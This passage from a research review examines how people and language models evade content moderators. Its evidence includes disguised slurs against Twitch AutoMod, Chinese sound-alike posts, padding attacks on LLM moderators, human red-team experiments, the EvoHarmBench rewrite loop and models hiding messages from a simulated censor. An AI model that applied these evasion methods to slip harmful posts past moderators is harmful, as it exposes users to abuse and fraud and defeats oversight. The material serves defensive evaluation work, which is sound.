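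Few of the misses in the other collections are evasion in the strict sense, because the writers had not disguised anything. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to check the messages AutoMod missed for swear words, and it found none in 89.8% of them. They then replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 missed messages that were offensive but contained no slurs. AutoMod caught all 110, and since the rest of each message was the same, the slur alone had changed the decision.

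If AutoMod depends on particular words, altering those words should defeat it. To simulate someone who knows this, the researchers chose 50 offensive words and phrases and had GPT-4o write seven sentences for each, one using the plain form and six using different disguises, such as added spaces, added punctuation and respellings that keep the sound. AutoMod caught all 50 plain forms. It caught 42% of the respellings that kept the sound, none of the phrases written backwards, and between 4% and 22% of each of the other four kinds.

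Readers may also miss a phrase written backwards, particularly in a fast-moving chat. The researchers say all the disguises preserve the meaning, but they report no test with readers. The seven sentences for each phrase also differed from each other, so the test didn't strictly compare plain and disguised versions of the same message. But the fall from 100% to 42% or less is probably too large for those differences to explain, especially as AutoMod seems to make little use of context.

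AutoMod recognised most disguises of a few notorious words. It caught every version of the most common racial slur except the reversed one. An average over 50 phrases can therefore hide large differences in detection rates between words.

The attacker in this test knew the filter's general weakness, but GPT-4o wrote all the sentences in advance and nobody revised the ones that were blocked. The test therefore belongs with fixed collections, even though it ran on a live service.

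Shukla and colleagues also measured how often AutoMod holds legitimate uses of sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden terms when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers had GPT-4o write friendly, neutral or educational sentences using 20 sensitive words or phrases, none of them slurs. AutoMod held 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. It held, for example, a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely. Simply making AutoMod look for more spellings of the same words would catch more disguised insults, but it would also hold more messages like this.

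### Sound-alikes in Chinese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace an offensive character with a harmless one that sounds the same. The altered text contains only ordinary characters, but in an odd combination. A reader can recover the original by saying it aloud, but a classifier trained on written text has no direct information about pronunciation.

Two collections of disguised posts test moderation systems in different ways. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) made *ToxiCloakCN* by taking posts from an older labelled collection and replacing words with sound-alikes or emoji. They found that language models were significantly worse at detecting offensive posts after the change. Because they had both versions of each post, they could attribute the difference to the disguise.

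PCR-ToxiCN, from 2025, consists of 500 offensive posts that users of RedNote, a Chinese social platform, had disguised with sound-alikes. The best language model tested scored 0.672 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The posts are better evidence of how people write than ToxiCloakCN's automatic replacements. But the dataset doesn't include plain versions of the posts, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the sound-alikes and how much from slang, sarcasm or missing context, which would have lowered the score anyway.

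### Current language models on disguised and padded text

Newer models often cope well with the simple disguises that defeated older classifiers. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five LLM moderators with Jev, a commercial product that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The LLM moderators were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of the Chinese model GLM. The researchers also tested two kinds of trained safety classifier, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but not on disguise or padding, because these classifiers can't answer the questions used in those tests.

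The researchers work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and the paper mentions no stake in any of the products. TypeSafe AI, which sells Jev, had acknowledged that hostile input could change Jev's answers but had published no figures.

The test used 100 harmful requests to an AI assistant and, for comparison, 100 harmless ones. The six systems caught between 79% and 89% of the harmful requests in plain form. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a system flagged the plain request but passed the disguised one. After they translated the requests into Chinese, success rates ranged from 8% to 14% across the systems, and the differences were small enough to be chance. When digits replaced some of the letters, Jev passed 9% of the requests it had flagged in plain form, but it passed none when the replacements were look-alike letters from another alphabet.

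Some of these successes may not be due to the disguise. When Li and colleagues sent the same plain requests again, the LLM moderators changed their decisions in about 5% to 9% of cases, and Jev did so in 1%. Not every change was from flagged to passed, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from the success rates. Still, a success rate of a few percent against an LLM moderator is hard to distinguish from its ordinary inconsistency.

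In the researchers' first run, an error in preparing the test set looked like a difference between products. The model that translated the requests silently refused 43% of them. The LLM moderators appeared to miss 23% to 38% of the translated requests, compared with 8% for Jev. But a refusal contains nothing harmful, so a moderator is right to pass it. Once the researchers had real translations of all 100 requests, the gap disappeared.

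Li and colleagues also surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. No system let through more than 5% of the requests it had previously flagged. The researchers consider this result inconclusive because nearly all of the requests were so obviously harmful that padding was unlikely to change the decision. Of the 79 plain requests that Jev blocked, only five scored within 0.2 of its threshold. The researchers tried to add borderline cases from another collection, but most of those scored even further from the threshold. Padding might still work on posts that score only slightly above a threshold.

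Jev also flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLM moderators. These false alarms make its resistance to disguise less valuable, although ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer of them because the harmless requests in this test were deliberately close to forbidden subjects.

These results don't apply directly to posts on a social platform. The evader in this test wants an AI assistant to understand the message, so the test can include encodings that few people could read. Fixed collections built from public posts are closer to what people write for each other, but most predate these models.

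### Words and claims in images

An unusual font, a busy background or a rotated line can make software misread the text in an image, so the classifier evaluates the wrong words.

In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same approach as MTTM to test moderation of toxic text turned into images. They studied 5,000 toxic items from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms and derived 21 rules for converting the text. They tried the resulting images on commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as a research model. Error rates reached 100% for the most successful combinations. As with MTTM, this is a maximum, and it includes failures to read the letters as well as to understand the words.

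EVADE-Bench (2025) tests whether models can detect forbidden product claims that sellers have disguised. It contains 2,833 Chinese texts and 13,961 images from six product categories, such as body shaping, height growth and health supplements. A seller may, for example, use a picture to imply that a pill makes children taller without saying so. Experts labelled the items according to advertising rules, and the 26 language and vision-language models tested frequently misclassified them. Besides reading the text correctly, a model has to infer what the seller is promising and whether the rules forbid it.

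### How the selection of posts distorts the score

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each catch 800 of 1,000 disguised posts. A researcher who can't use all 1,000 keeps only the 200 that A missed, because these look like the most interesting cases.

| Posts in the test | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| The 200 that A missed, if B's mistakes are unrelated to A's | 0% | 80% |
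| The 200 that A missed, if B also missed 120 of them | 0% | 40% |

The two classifiers are equally good, but B looks much better in both of the smaller tests. B's score depends mainly on how many of its mistakes it shares with A, so the test can also make B look worse than it is.

Posts collected from a live platform have the same bias. The posts in PCR-ToxiCN were online when the researchers collected them, so RedNote's moderation had either passed them or not yet acted. A language model might catch two-thirds of these posts and still be worse than RedNote's system, which may have already removed thousands of other disguised posts. For the same reason, a model that misses most of the posts in such a collection would not necessarily miss most of the disguised posts on the platform.

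Choosing only posts that a classifier caught in plain form has the opposite effect. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock did this with GPT-4o in their study of COVID-19 misinformation. It was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the disguise, but it guaranteed GPT-4o a perfect score on the undisguised posts, while the other models could miss some of them.

Public collections also become less useful over time because developers train language models on web text, which may include the test posts and their labels. A correct answer may then show only that the model memorized the label. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's written rules to seven open language models and tested them on 10,000 messages from their four collections. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. All four collections had been public for at least two years when those models came out,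 so memorization may account for some of the gap. The study did not test the models on unpublished messages, which could have shown how much.

Keeping part of a collection private reduces this problem but makes the results harder for others to check. Le and colleagues withheld ANTHRO's full dictionary to prevent misuse, and this also makes it harder for developers to train on it. Ye and colleagues published NoisyHate in full.

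Even a sound test describes a commercial service only on the day of the test. Shukla and colleagues informed Twitch of their findings before publication, so Twitch could have changed AutoMod in response before most people read about them. Li and colleagues could specify the exact version of Jev they tested, but many services don't offer that choice. A tester who returns to a service later should therefore rerun the plain posts along with the disguised ones. Otherwise, a service that has started to flag more of everything would appear to have become more resistant to disguise.

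## What happens when people are asked to beat a classifier?

A person who wants a blocked post to be read would reword it and try again, but testing a classifier on a fixed set of posts doesn't measure this. In a handful of experiments, researchers recruited people to reword and retry posts against a working classifier and recorded how often they succeeded.

### Rewriting spam with 20 tries

*Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant received one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 tries at rewriting it to pass a filter while staying close to the original. After each try, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if it hadn't, how many points they had earned. The first five tries were practice. Participants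 earned between $1 and $5, depending on their best score, and could do a second task with a different email.

The filter looked for 500 words that helped to separate spam from ordinary mail, and it classified about 91% of emails correctly. The score for a message that passed was

$$100\,e^{-1.5c}$$

where *c* measures how far the participant had moved from the original in the words the filter looked for. An unchanged email that somehow passed would therefore earn 100. In some tasks every such change counted. In others, participants could replace a word with a synonym, or with a spelling one or two characters away, at no cost. Nobody read the results to check whether the spam still made sense.

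In randomly chosen tasks, the researchers added noise to the filter by reversing each decision with 10% probability, without telling the participants. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that different emails are comparable. The last column comes from a model of the participants' behaviour, described below.

| | Participants | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable filter, every change counts | 24.0 | 28.6 |
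| Reliable filter, substitutions free | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| Noisy filter, every change counts | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Noisy filter, substitutions free | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The reliable filter blocked 77% of messages, and the noisy one, which reversed some decisions at random, blocked 82%. Because the filter blocked most messages, random reversals should have let more through. The noisy filter would have blocked about 72% if participants had edited equally well in both conditions, so the effect on their editing was larger than the 5-point difference between the filters. Most reversals let through a message that would otherwise have been blocked. Participants who built on that version were likely to fail next time, and the odds of a block were more than 20 times higher right after a reversed decision.

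But this defence works only on people who don't know about it. If the filter reverses each decision independently, unaltered spam gets through one time in ten. A participant who knew this could have sent the original email on all 15 scored tries, with a 79% chance of a perfect score. A spammer who sends thousands of copies gets the same benefit without knowing anything about the filter. Noise also blocks one harmless message in ten, so it would have flagged about 97 permitted posts in the Bluesky sample of 1,000. Ke and colleagues recommend only a small amount of noise and acknowledge that it makes a filter less accurate.

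They also found that an email was harder to disguise when the filter checked for a larger share of its words. In the tasks with noise, an increase of ten percentage points in that share roughly doubled the odds of a block. Engineers often reduce the number of words a classifier considers, and this result suggests that doing so helps evaders. However, the researchers compared ten different emails instead of varying the share for the same email, so other differences between the emails could explain part of the result.

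Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of participants' edits. More than 45% of the edits replaced a word with one that differed by only one or two characters. Some of these pairs were similar by coincidence, because many short words are nearly alike, but over a fifth of the two-character changes produced something that isn't in a dictionary.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people give up when a filter blocks them, which the Roblox recordings couldn't show. Participants spent more time on their next try after their score improved, and less after two blocked messages in a row. Platforms may therefore discourage evaders by giving them no sign of progress.

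Ke and colleagues built the model in the table by training a separate predictor for each word the filter checked for. Each predictor used the participant's last two versions, the feedback and some personal details to predict whether the participant would add or remove that word next. Other predictors estimated whether a participant would replace a deleted word with a substitute. The predictions were right more than 97% of the time, but most words probably stay the same from one try to the next, so always predicting "no change" would also score well. The simulated scores, which are a better test, were close to the real ones and showed the same effect of noise. However, the researchers had fitted the model to this experiment and report no trial with a different filter.

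### When the classifier learns between rounds

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made their classifier harder to beat as the experiment went on. They first trained a BERT model on toxic comments from Wikipedia. Then they asked crowdworkers to write messages that would not be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online" but that the classifier would allow. Workers could earn five points per game, had two tries for each point, and saw only the classifier's decision. Points did not affect their pay, though the researchers gave bonuses for good effort.

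After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and began another round. From then on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. After three rounds, they instead asked workers to write an offensive reply to an existing conversation.

| Round | Messages that passed | Average points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 4.56 |
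| 2 | 31% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.60 |
| Replies in a conversation | 77% | 2.89 |

The two figures in the last row are inconsistent. If 77% of messages passed and workers had two tries per point, they should have averaged more than four points. The same calculation nearly matches the reported average in each of the other three rounds. Replies were evidently easier to get past the classifier than the messages in round 3, but it is unclear how much easier.

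The classifier had learned from single messages, but many of the replies were offensive only in context. For example, when one speaker said they loved reading, a worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count".

Workers in the earlier rounds had also moved away from obvious abuse. Profanity appeared in 18% of messages when researchers simply asked people for something offensive, but in only 2.6% of successful attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. Successful attackers relied more on negation, figurative language and insults that require some knowledge of the world to understand. They had no original message to disguise, so if the classifier caught one insult, they could write a completely different one. The experiment therefore measures how easily people can find something that a classifier misses, which is easier than getting one particular message through.

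Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in *Learning from the Worst* to create DynaHate, the dataset on which Twitch's AutoMod later did no better than chance. They trained 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour over four months. The annotators typed text into a website and saw immediately whether they had fooled the classifier. They tried to write both hateful text that the classifier would pass and harmless text that it would flag. The researchers set no fixed number of tries and kept failed attempts in the dataset, so the error rates below are shares of everything the annotators entered.

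The instructions changed each round. Annotators used their own ideas in round 1 and a list of known weaknesses in round 2. In round 3 they took inspiration from real hateful content online, and in round 4 each focused on hatred of one group.

| Round | All entries misjudged | Hateful entries passed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
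| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two columns for rounds 1 and 4, but its other figures agree with the version here.)

Vidgen and colleagues emphasise that the overall error rate fell as the rounds progressed, but after round 2 the classifier improved only on harmless text. The share of hateful entries that got past it, which is what matters to an evader, was slightly higher in round 4 than in round 2.

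The classifier may still have been getting better at detecting hate despite the constant error rate, because the annotators were improving too. The entries had also changed. From round 2 onwards, half of them were small edits that reversed the meaning of an earlier entry, and annotators wrote these without feedback.

People also found the later entries harder to judge. Other annotators checked the labels, and their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.82 out of 1 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. Experts settled the disputes, but trained people evidently disagreed about some of the text that fooled the classifier. The classifiers missed clear threats least often, at 18%, compared with 46% of indirect hostility and 55% of statements supporting hateful groups or acts.

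### Do people need fewer tries than a program?

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares people with four attack programs on the same task. The classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, so this was not a moderation test. The attackers had to reverse its label by replacing individual words, without adding or deleting any. The 43 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each received $12.40 whether or not they succeeded. They worked on four reviews, made at least 15 changes to each, and saw the classifier's response after every change. The researchers told them to preserve the meaning and grammar. Other crowdworkers then judged whether each altered review still expressed the original opinion.

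| Attacker | Reversed the label | Successes that kept the opinion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The last column covers only successes that kept the review's opinion. People needed far fewer queries than any of the programs, but they were the worst at keeping the opinion. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people succeeded and kept the opinion for about 28% of the reviews, compared with 33% for Genetic and 92% for TextFooler. These figures are approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that readers rated as exactly neutral.

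The figure of 10.9 also leaves out the queries that the software made to help people. The interface highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's confidence. To find them, the software replaced each word in turn with an unknown token and checked the classifier's response, which takes about 200 queries for a 200-word review.

The researchers also found no significant difference in naturalness between people's text and that of any of the programs, among successful attacks that kept the opinion. At most about 50 of these attacks were written by people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People did introduce grammatical errors less often than three of the four programs.

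The task was hard because participants had to keep the meaning. In a practice task, the same participants could swap words without keeping the meaning, and they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. When they wrote a misleading review from scratch, they succeeded 80% of the time. A person trying to evade moderation has to keep her message, as in the main task, but can rewrite the whole sentence. Mozes and colleagues suggest that the word-swapping rule may be unrealistic and propose letting people rephrase.

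### How long does a success take?

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured effort by working time because the number of tries is a poor measure. They built a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to reject any machine-written story sentence in which a character gets hurt. Paid contractors edited passages that described injuries until the classifier accepted one, and they could check its score as often as they liked.

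Some contractors also had a tool that highlighted influential words and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the score. The highlighting used gradients, which an ordinary platform user would not have. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | Classifier retrained on earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
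| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

A fixed test set would have shown no difference between the two classifiers. In a large sample of ordinary passages, each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Yet a person working without the tool could get past the original classifier in 20 minutes. The researchers got the low miss rate by setting the threshold so strictly that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. A social platform could not use such a strict threshold, because it would delete about a quarter of its permitted posts.

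Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time by the number of successes, and the result can differ from the time to the first success. Suppose an attacker takes three hours to find a trick that works, then uses it nine more times at five minutes each. The average is 22.5 minutes per success, even though the first took three hours. The time to the first success shows how long a new classifier resists someone who doesn't know its weaknesses, while the average better indicates how much an experienced evader can post. A study that measures time to the first success also has to include the people who never succeed, because leaving them out would make the classifier look easier to beat.

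Neither measure means much without a standard for what counts as a success. The contractors tended to submit examples with borderline injuries, especially against the retrained classifier. A researcher blindly rated ten examples per classifier and found those that beat the retrained one somewhat milder. The attackers may therefore have spent some of the added time producing milder examples. The researchers produced more blatant examples when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched in different ways.

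### How paid attackers differ from evaders

Ke and colleagues wanted to study spammers but could not recruit enough of them. They defend using Mechanical Turk by citing evidence that experiments there often give the same results as those in physical laboratories. This is a good reason to accept online volunteers in place of laboratory volunteers, but it doesn't show that either group behaves like people who make a living from spam.

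Recruited attackers have some advantages over real evaders. They get an answer within seconds, often with an exact score, and they have no account to lose. The contractors who needed 20 minutes would have needed much longer on a platform that took a day to respond.

Recruited attackers also lack a community that shares disguises and codes. In DynaHate, other annotators had to agree that an entry was hateful, so a newly invented code word would have failed the check even if a real group could have understood it. Word swaps in the film-review experiment also had to make sense to strangers. We can therefore learn very little about coded language from these experiments.

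The difference in motive could bias the results in either direction. Someone who posts an insult in a moment of anger may give up after being blocked once, while Mozes and colleagues' participants had to make 15 changes to every review. A fraudster whose income depends on getting past the classifier may keep trying for weeks, much longer than a crowdworker would. *APEACH* (2022), which describes another collection of hate speech by paid writers, also points out that researchers have to identify workers to pay them, and that this loss of anonymity may make the writing less natural.

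The researchers' rules can also exclude what an evader would do. Some DynaHate annotators found a sentence pattern that fooled the classifier and reused it with one group's name after another. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates because they wanted varied data, but an evader would keep using one as long as it worked. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), a German project with four rounds of attacks, also aimed to improve a classifier through training. Data that is good for training need not resemble the mix of attempts that a platform receives.

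Results can also depend on which people take part. In DynaHate's second round, the classifier did well on entries by annotators whose other entries were in its training data, but its performance dropped substantially on entries by annotators it had not learned from. The team had only 20 annotators, partly because the researchers had to train them and protect their welfare while they wrote hateful text. A group that small can't represent all the ways users write.

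Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. If the same kind of contractor takes twice as long to beat one classifier as another, the lack of a real motive and of any risk of a ban affects both results. Conditions on a platform can still reverse the finding. For example, noise hindered people with 20 tries, but it would help a spammer with thousands of messages. A more realistic experiment could recruit groups of friends, delay telling them the classifier's decisions, and remove them after a few blocked messages. The friends could also judge whether they understood the messages that got through.

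All the classifiers in these experiments are older than today's LLM moderators. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which recruited people attack an LLM moderator, though some may exist. Researchers such as Jian and colleagues have instead automated the evasion attempts. It is therefore still unknown how many tries or minutes a person would need to evade a current LLM moderator.

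## Can a language model stand in for a person who keeps trying?

Recruiting people to attack a classifier is slow and expensive, and researchers have to do it again whenever the platform changes the classifier. A language model that rewrites and resubmits blocked posts can repeat the test as often as needed. But unless it rewrites, learns and gives up roughly as ordinary evaders do, its success rate can't predict theirs.

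### How EvoHarmBench works

EvoHarmBench, which Jian and colleagues at Alibaba published in August 2026, starts with 5,002 Chinese posts by real users of shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had got past the platform's moderation before a user reported it, and a language model had judged that it contained a disguise. Five professional moderators annotated the posts. Two of them independently recorded each post's category, plain meaning and type of disguise, and a third checked the result. About 1,000 posts fall into each of five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that directs readers to an outside contact.

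Software grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. For each cluster, the simulated evader looks for one strategy, a written description of how to disguise a text, that works on all the posts. Jian and colleagues chose this design because real evaders reuse methods that succeed. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
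2. The moderator under test reads each rewrite and decides whether to pass or block it, with a short written reason.
3. A language model compares the rewrite with the original post and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
4. A language model reads all the results, including the moderator's reasons, works out whether the main problem is detection or lost meaning, and proposes a new strategy.

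The program keeps the new strategy only if it raises the cluster's score, and it stops after twelve rounds. The score is the share of posts whose rewrites pass, with each rewrite weighted by its rating for keeping the post's meaning. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 3 adds half as much as a 5. The published success rate is the share of rewrites that pass with a rating of at least 3. For an advertisement with contact details, a 3 means that a reader could recover most of the details, but only after considerable thought.

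The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, does the rewriting, rating and revising. Jian and colleagues chose it because it is less cautious than the leading models about producing this kind of text.

### Seven moderators before and after

The main test used seven leading language models as moderators. The first column of figures gives the share of the original posts that each model missed, and the second gives the success rate after twelve rounds.

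| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the posts that got through after twelve rounds must be ones the moderator had already missed in their original form. Even if all of those got through again, the loop must have got at least 68% of the originally caught posts past the moderator. In one cluster of posts promoting social media contacts, the moderators caught every original, and the loop then succeeded 94.2% of the time on average.

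The loop was most successful with pornography, at 91.7%, and least successful with abuse, at 62.5%. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The loop succeeded even more often when smaller open models were the moderators, at 91.2% on average, and fine-tuning them on ordinary moderation data made little difference.

To test how well an evader could do by practising on a substitute model, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the success rate against the model the evader had practised on.

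That fraction overstates how well the disguises transfer, because these three moderators miss 32% to 37% of the posts with no rewriting at all. Compared with that baseline, the transferred rewrites raised the rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, and practising on the target itself raised it by 36 to 41. An evader who practised on the wrong model would thus keep roughly two-fifths to a half of the advantage. (The comparison is approximate, because the baseline covers all the posts and the transfer test only samples.)

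### How human is the simulated evader?

Unlike a user on a platform, the simulated evader sees the moderator's explanation, which can show exactly what got the post flagged, so it doesn't have to guess what to change. Running the loop without the explanations would show how much they help, but Jian and colleagues report no such test.

The simulated evader also gets far more practice than most people. It can try thirteen strategies, including the starting one, on an average of 22 posts per cluster, or about 280 submissions, with no delay and no risk of a ban.

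In other ways, the language model has fewer options than a person. It has to fit the whole message into one post, whereas the most common technique in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* was to resend a masked sentence in pieces. It also can't use a code word that friends have agreed on in advance. Testing with a model could therefore miss weaknesses that ordinary users find easily.

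The program chooses strategies by their results on the same posts it uses to calculate the final success rate. Because each cluster is small and the rewriting is partly random, a strategy can score well just because it happens to suit those posts. Trying the final strategy on new posts from the same cluster would be a fairer test of whether it can be reused. Jian and colleagues repeated the loop three times on 20 clusters against three small models, and each model's results varied by less than two percentage points, though the success rates could still be too high in every run.

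### A different model in the evader's place

To see how much their results depended on DeepSeek, Jian and colleagues replaced it with two other models and ran the loop against the same moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model that rewrites, rates and revises | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

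With Qwen, twelve rounds of rewriting achieved little more than sending the original posts. GPT-5.5 did much worse, because it refused, issued a warning or wrote something harmless in about 79% of cases. It succeeded in about 60% of the remaining cases, so its low overall score mostly reflects its safety training. A platform that used a cautious model as the evader might wrongly conclude that its moderator was very hard to beat.

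The replacement model also rates whether the meaning has survived, so some of the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen may come from stricter ratings instead of weaker disguises. Using the same rater for every writer would separate these two effects. The success rate against the same moderator can be 12%, 40% or 73% depending on the model used, and the experiment gives no reason to think that DeepSeek is the closest of the three to a human evader.

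Jian and colleagues call the evasion human-like, and their experts described how people had disguised the original posts. The researchers say these descriptions helped set the starting strategies, but the one strategy printed in the paper is a general instruction that would suit any cluster. They also don't compare the loop's successive attempts with people's. Their collection couldn't support that comparison, because it contains the posts that got through and not the failed attempts that may have come before.

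### What the moderators had to decide

The moderators had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid blocking innocent users. Jian and colleagues correctly point out that the same instructions applied to the original posts, so leniency alone can't explain the increase from 38.4% to 80.3%. Leniency may still have contributed, though. Disguising a post makes the evidence less clear, so an instruction to pass unclear cases could help the rewritten posts more than the originals.

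Like NoisyHate, the benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how many more of them stricter instructions would wrongly block. For the same reason, it can't show whether GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1 because it recognizes disguises better or because it blocks more posts of every kind.

For some advertisements, the test may count a correct decision as a mistake. Under the moderators' instructions, a vague invitation to get in touch breaks no rule unless the post includes identifiable contact details. But under the guide for rating meaning, a rewrite of an advertisement that had no contact details still counts as readable if its promotional purpose survives. A moderator that passed such a post could have been following its instructions.

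### Is 80.3% a lower bound?

To check the ratings, the researchers sampled 520 final rewrites from the tests of all thirteen moderators, half rated 3 or higher and half rated lower, and kept the 438 that had passed moderation. Two human annotators judged whether each rewrite still conveyed the original harmful intent, and a supervisor made the final decision.

| | Still harmful, according to people | No longer harmful, according to people |
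|---|---|---|
| The model rated the meaning as preserved | 228 | 44 |
| The model rated the meaning as lost | 128 | 38 |

The model's precision was therefore 83.8% (228 of 272) and its recall 64.0% (228 of 356), with the overall agreement of 60.7% mentioned earlier. (The published counts can't be completely right, because the researchers say they drew only 260 rewrites with a rating of at least 3.)

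Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate is a conservative lower bound because the model wrongly rejected 128 rewrites and wrongly accepted only 44. But they deliberately sampled equal numbers of high and low ratings. High ratings are far more common in the main test, so false acceptances affect the success rate much more there than in the sample.

The calculation is easy to redo with the right proportions. If 83.8% of the reported successes are real, they make up 67.3% of all rewrites. To this we have to add the rewrites that passed moderation but that the model wrongly rated as unreadable. Let *u* be the share of all rewrites that passed with a low rating. People considered 128 of the 166 such rewrites in the sample harmful, or 77.1%, so the corrected success rate is

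$$67.3\%+0.771\,u$$

For the corrected rate to reach the reported 80.3%, *u* would have to be about 17%. The rewrites that didn't count as successes make up only 19.7% of the total, so the moderators would need to have passed nearly all of them. In the sample, they passed only about 64% of the rewrites with low ratings. If the same was true in the main test, *u* was at most 12.6% and the corrected rate was at most about 77%.

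These figures are rough because the sample also includes the smaller moderators and its counts are inconsistent. They suggest that 80.3% is a slight overestimate, not a lower bound. The main finding still holds, since even 67.3% is far above the 38.4% of original posts that the moderators missed.

The model's ratings are a poor guide to whether a person would consider a rewrite harmful, although the loop uses them to decide which strategies to keep. People found harmful meaning in 83.8% of the rewrites that the model accepted and in 77.1% of those it rejected, a difference that could be due to chance. The annotators also needed to know the original meaning to judge whether it had survived, so the human check may overestimate how often it does.

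### Two models and a simulated censor

In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models exchange forbidden information while another model supervised them. The supervisor first checked a list of keywords and then read the conversation. If it found a violation, it stopped the conversation and explained why, and the participants revised their approach before the next one. If a conversation reached the end, each participant had to state what it had learned from the other. This tests communication better than EvoHarmBench does, because the recipient doesn't have the original message.

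In the simplest task, each of two participants had to convey a number between 1 and 100 without mentioning numbers. One had 58 and hinted at it by describing a balanced seesaw. The other had 32. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got better at avoiding the supervisor with practice, and GPT-4 took seven rounds to reach the level that GPT-3.5 reached after 17. Partners guessed 58 more accurately than 32, which Cai and colleagues attribute to 58 being easier to describe. But a partner who understood nothing and always guessed 50 would also be closer to 58, so some of the measured accuracy has nothing to do with communication.

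Another task simulated an illegal pet sale because the models' usage policies ruled out the drug deal the researchers had first planned. In a third, four participants had to post ten replies to a forum discussion about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea. GPT-4 needed 27 attempts in the first round and GPT-3.5 needed 102. After ten rounds, the averages were about 12 attempts for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 eventually used metaphors, while GPT-3.5 stopped mentioning the water directly. Avoiding the subject may get a reply past the censor without conveying the intended message.

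A successor by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, treats strategies as a population that evolves. The program records how often each strategy succeeds and gives it the score

$$\frac{S_i}{T_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_i}}$$

where *S* is the strategy's number of successes, *T* with the subscript is the number of times the participants have used it, *T* alone is the total for all strategies, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours those that the participants have rarely tried. The program selects strategies partly at random according to these scores, sometimes combines two, and adds new ones based on recent violations. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as participants, this worked better over many rounds than replacing the whole set of strategies each time.

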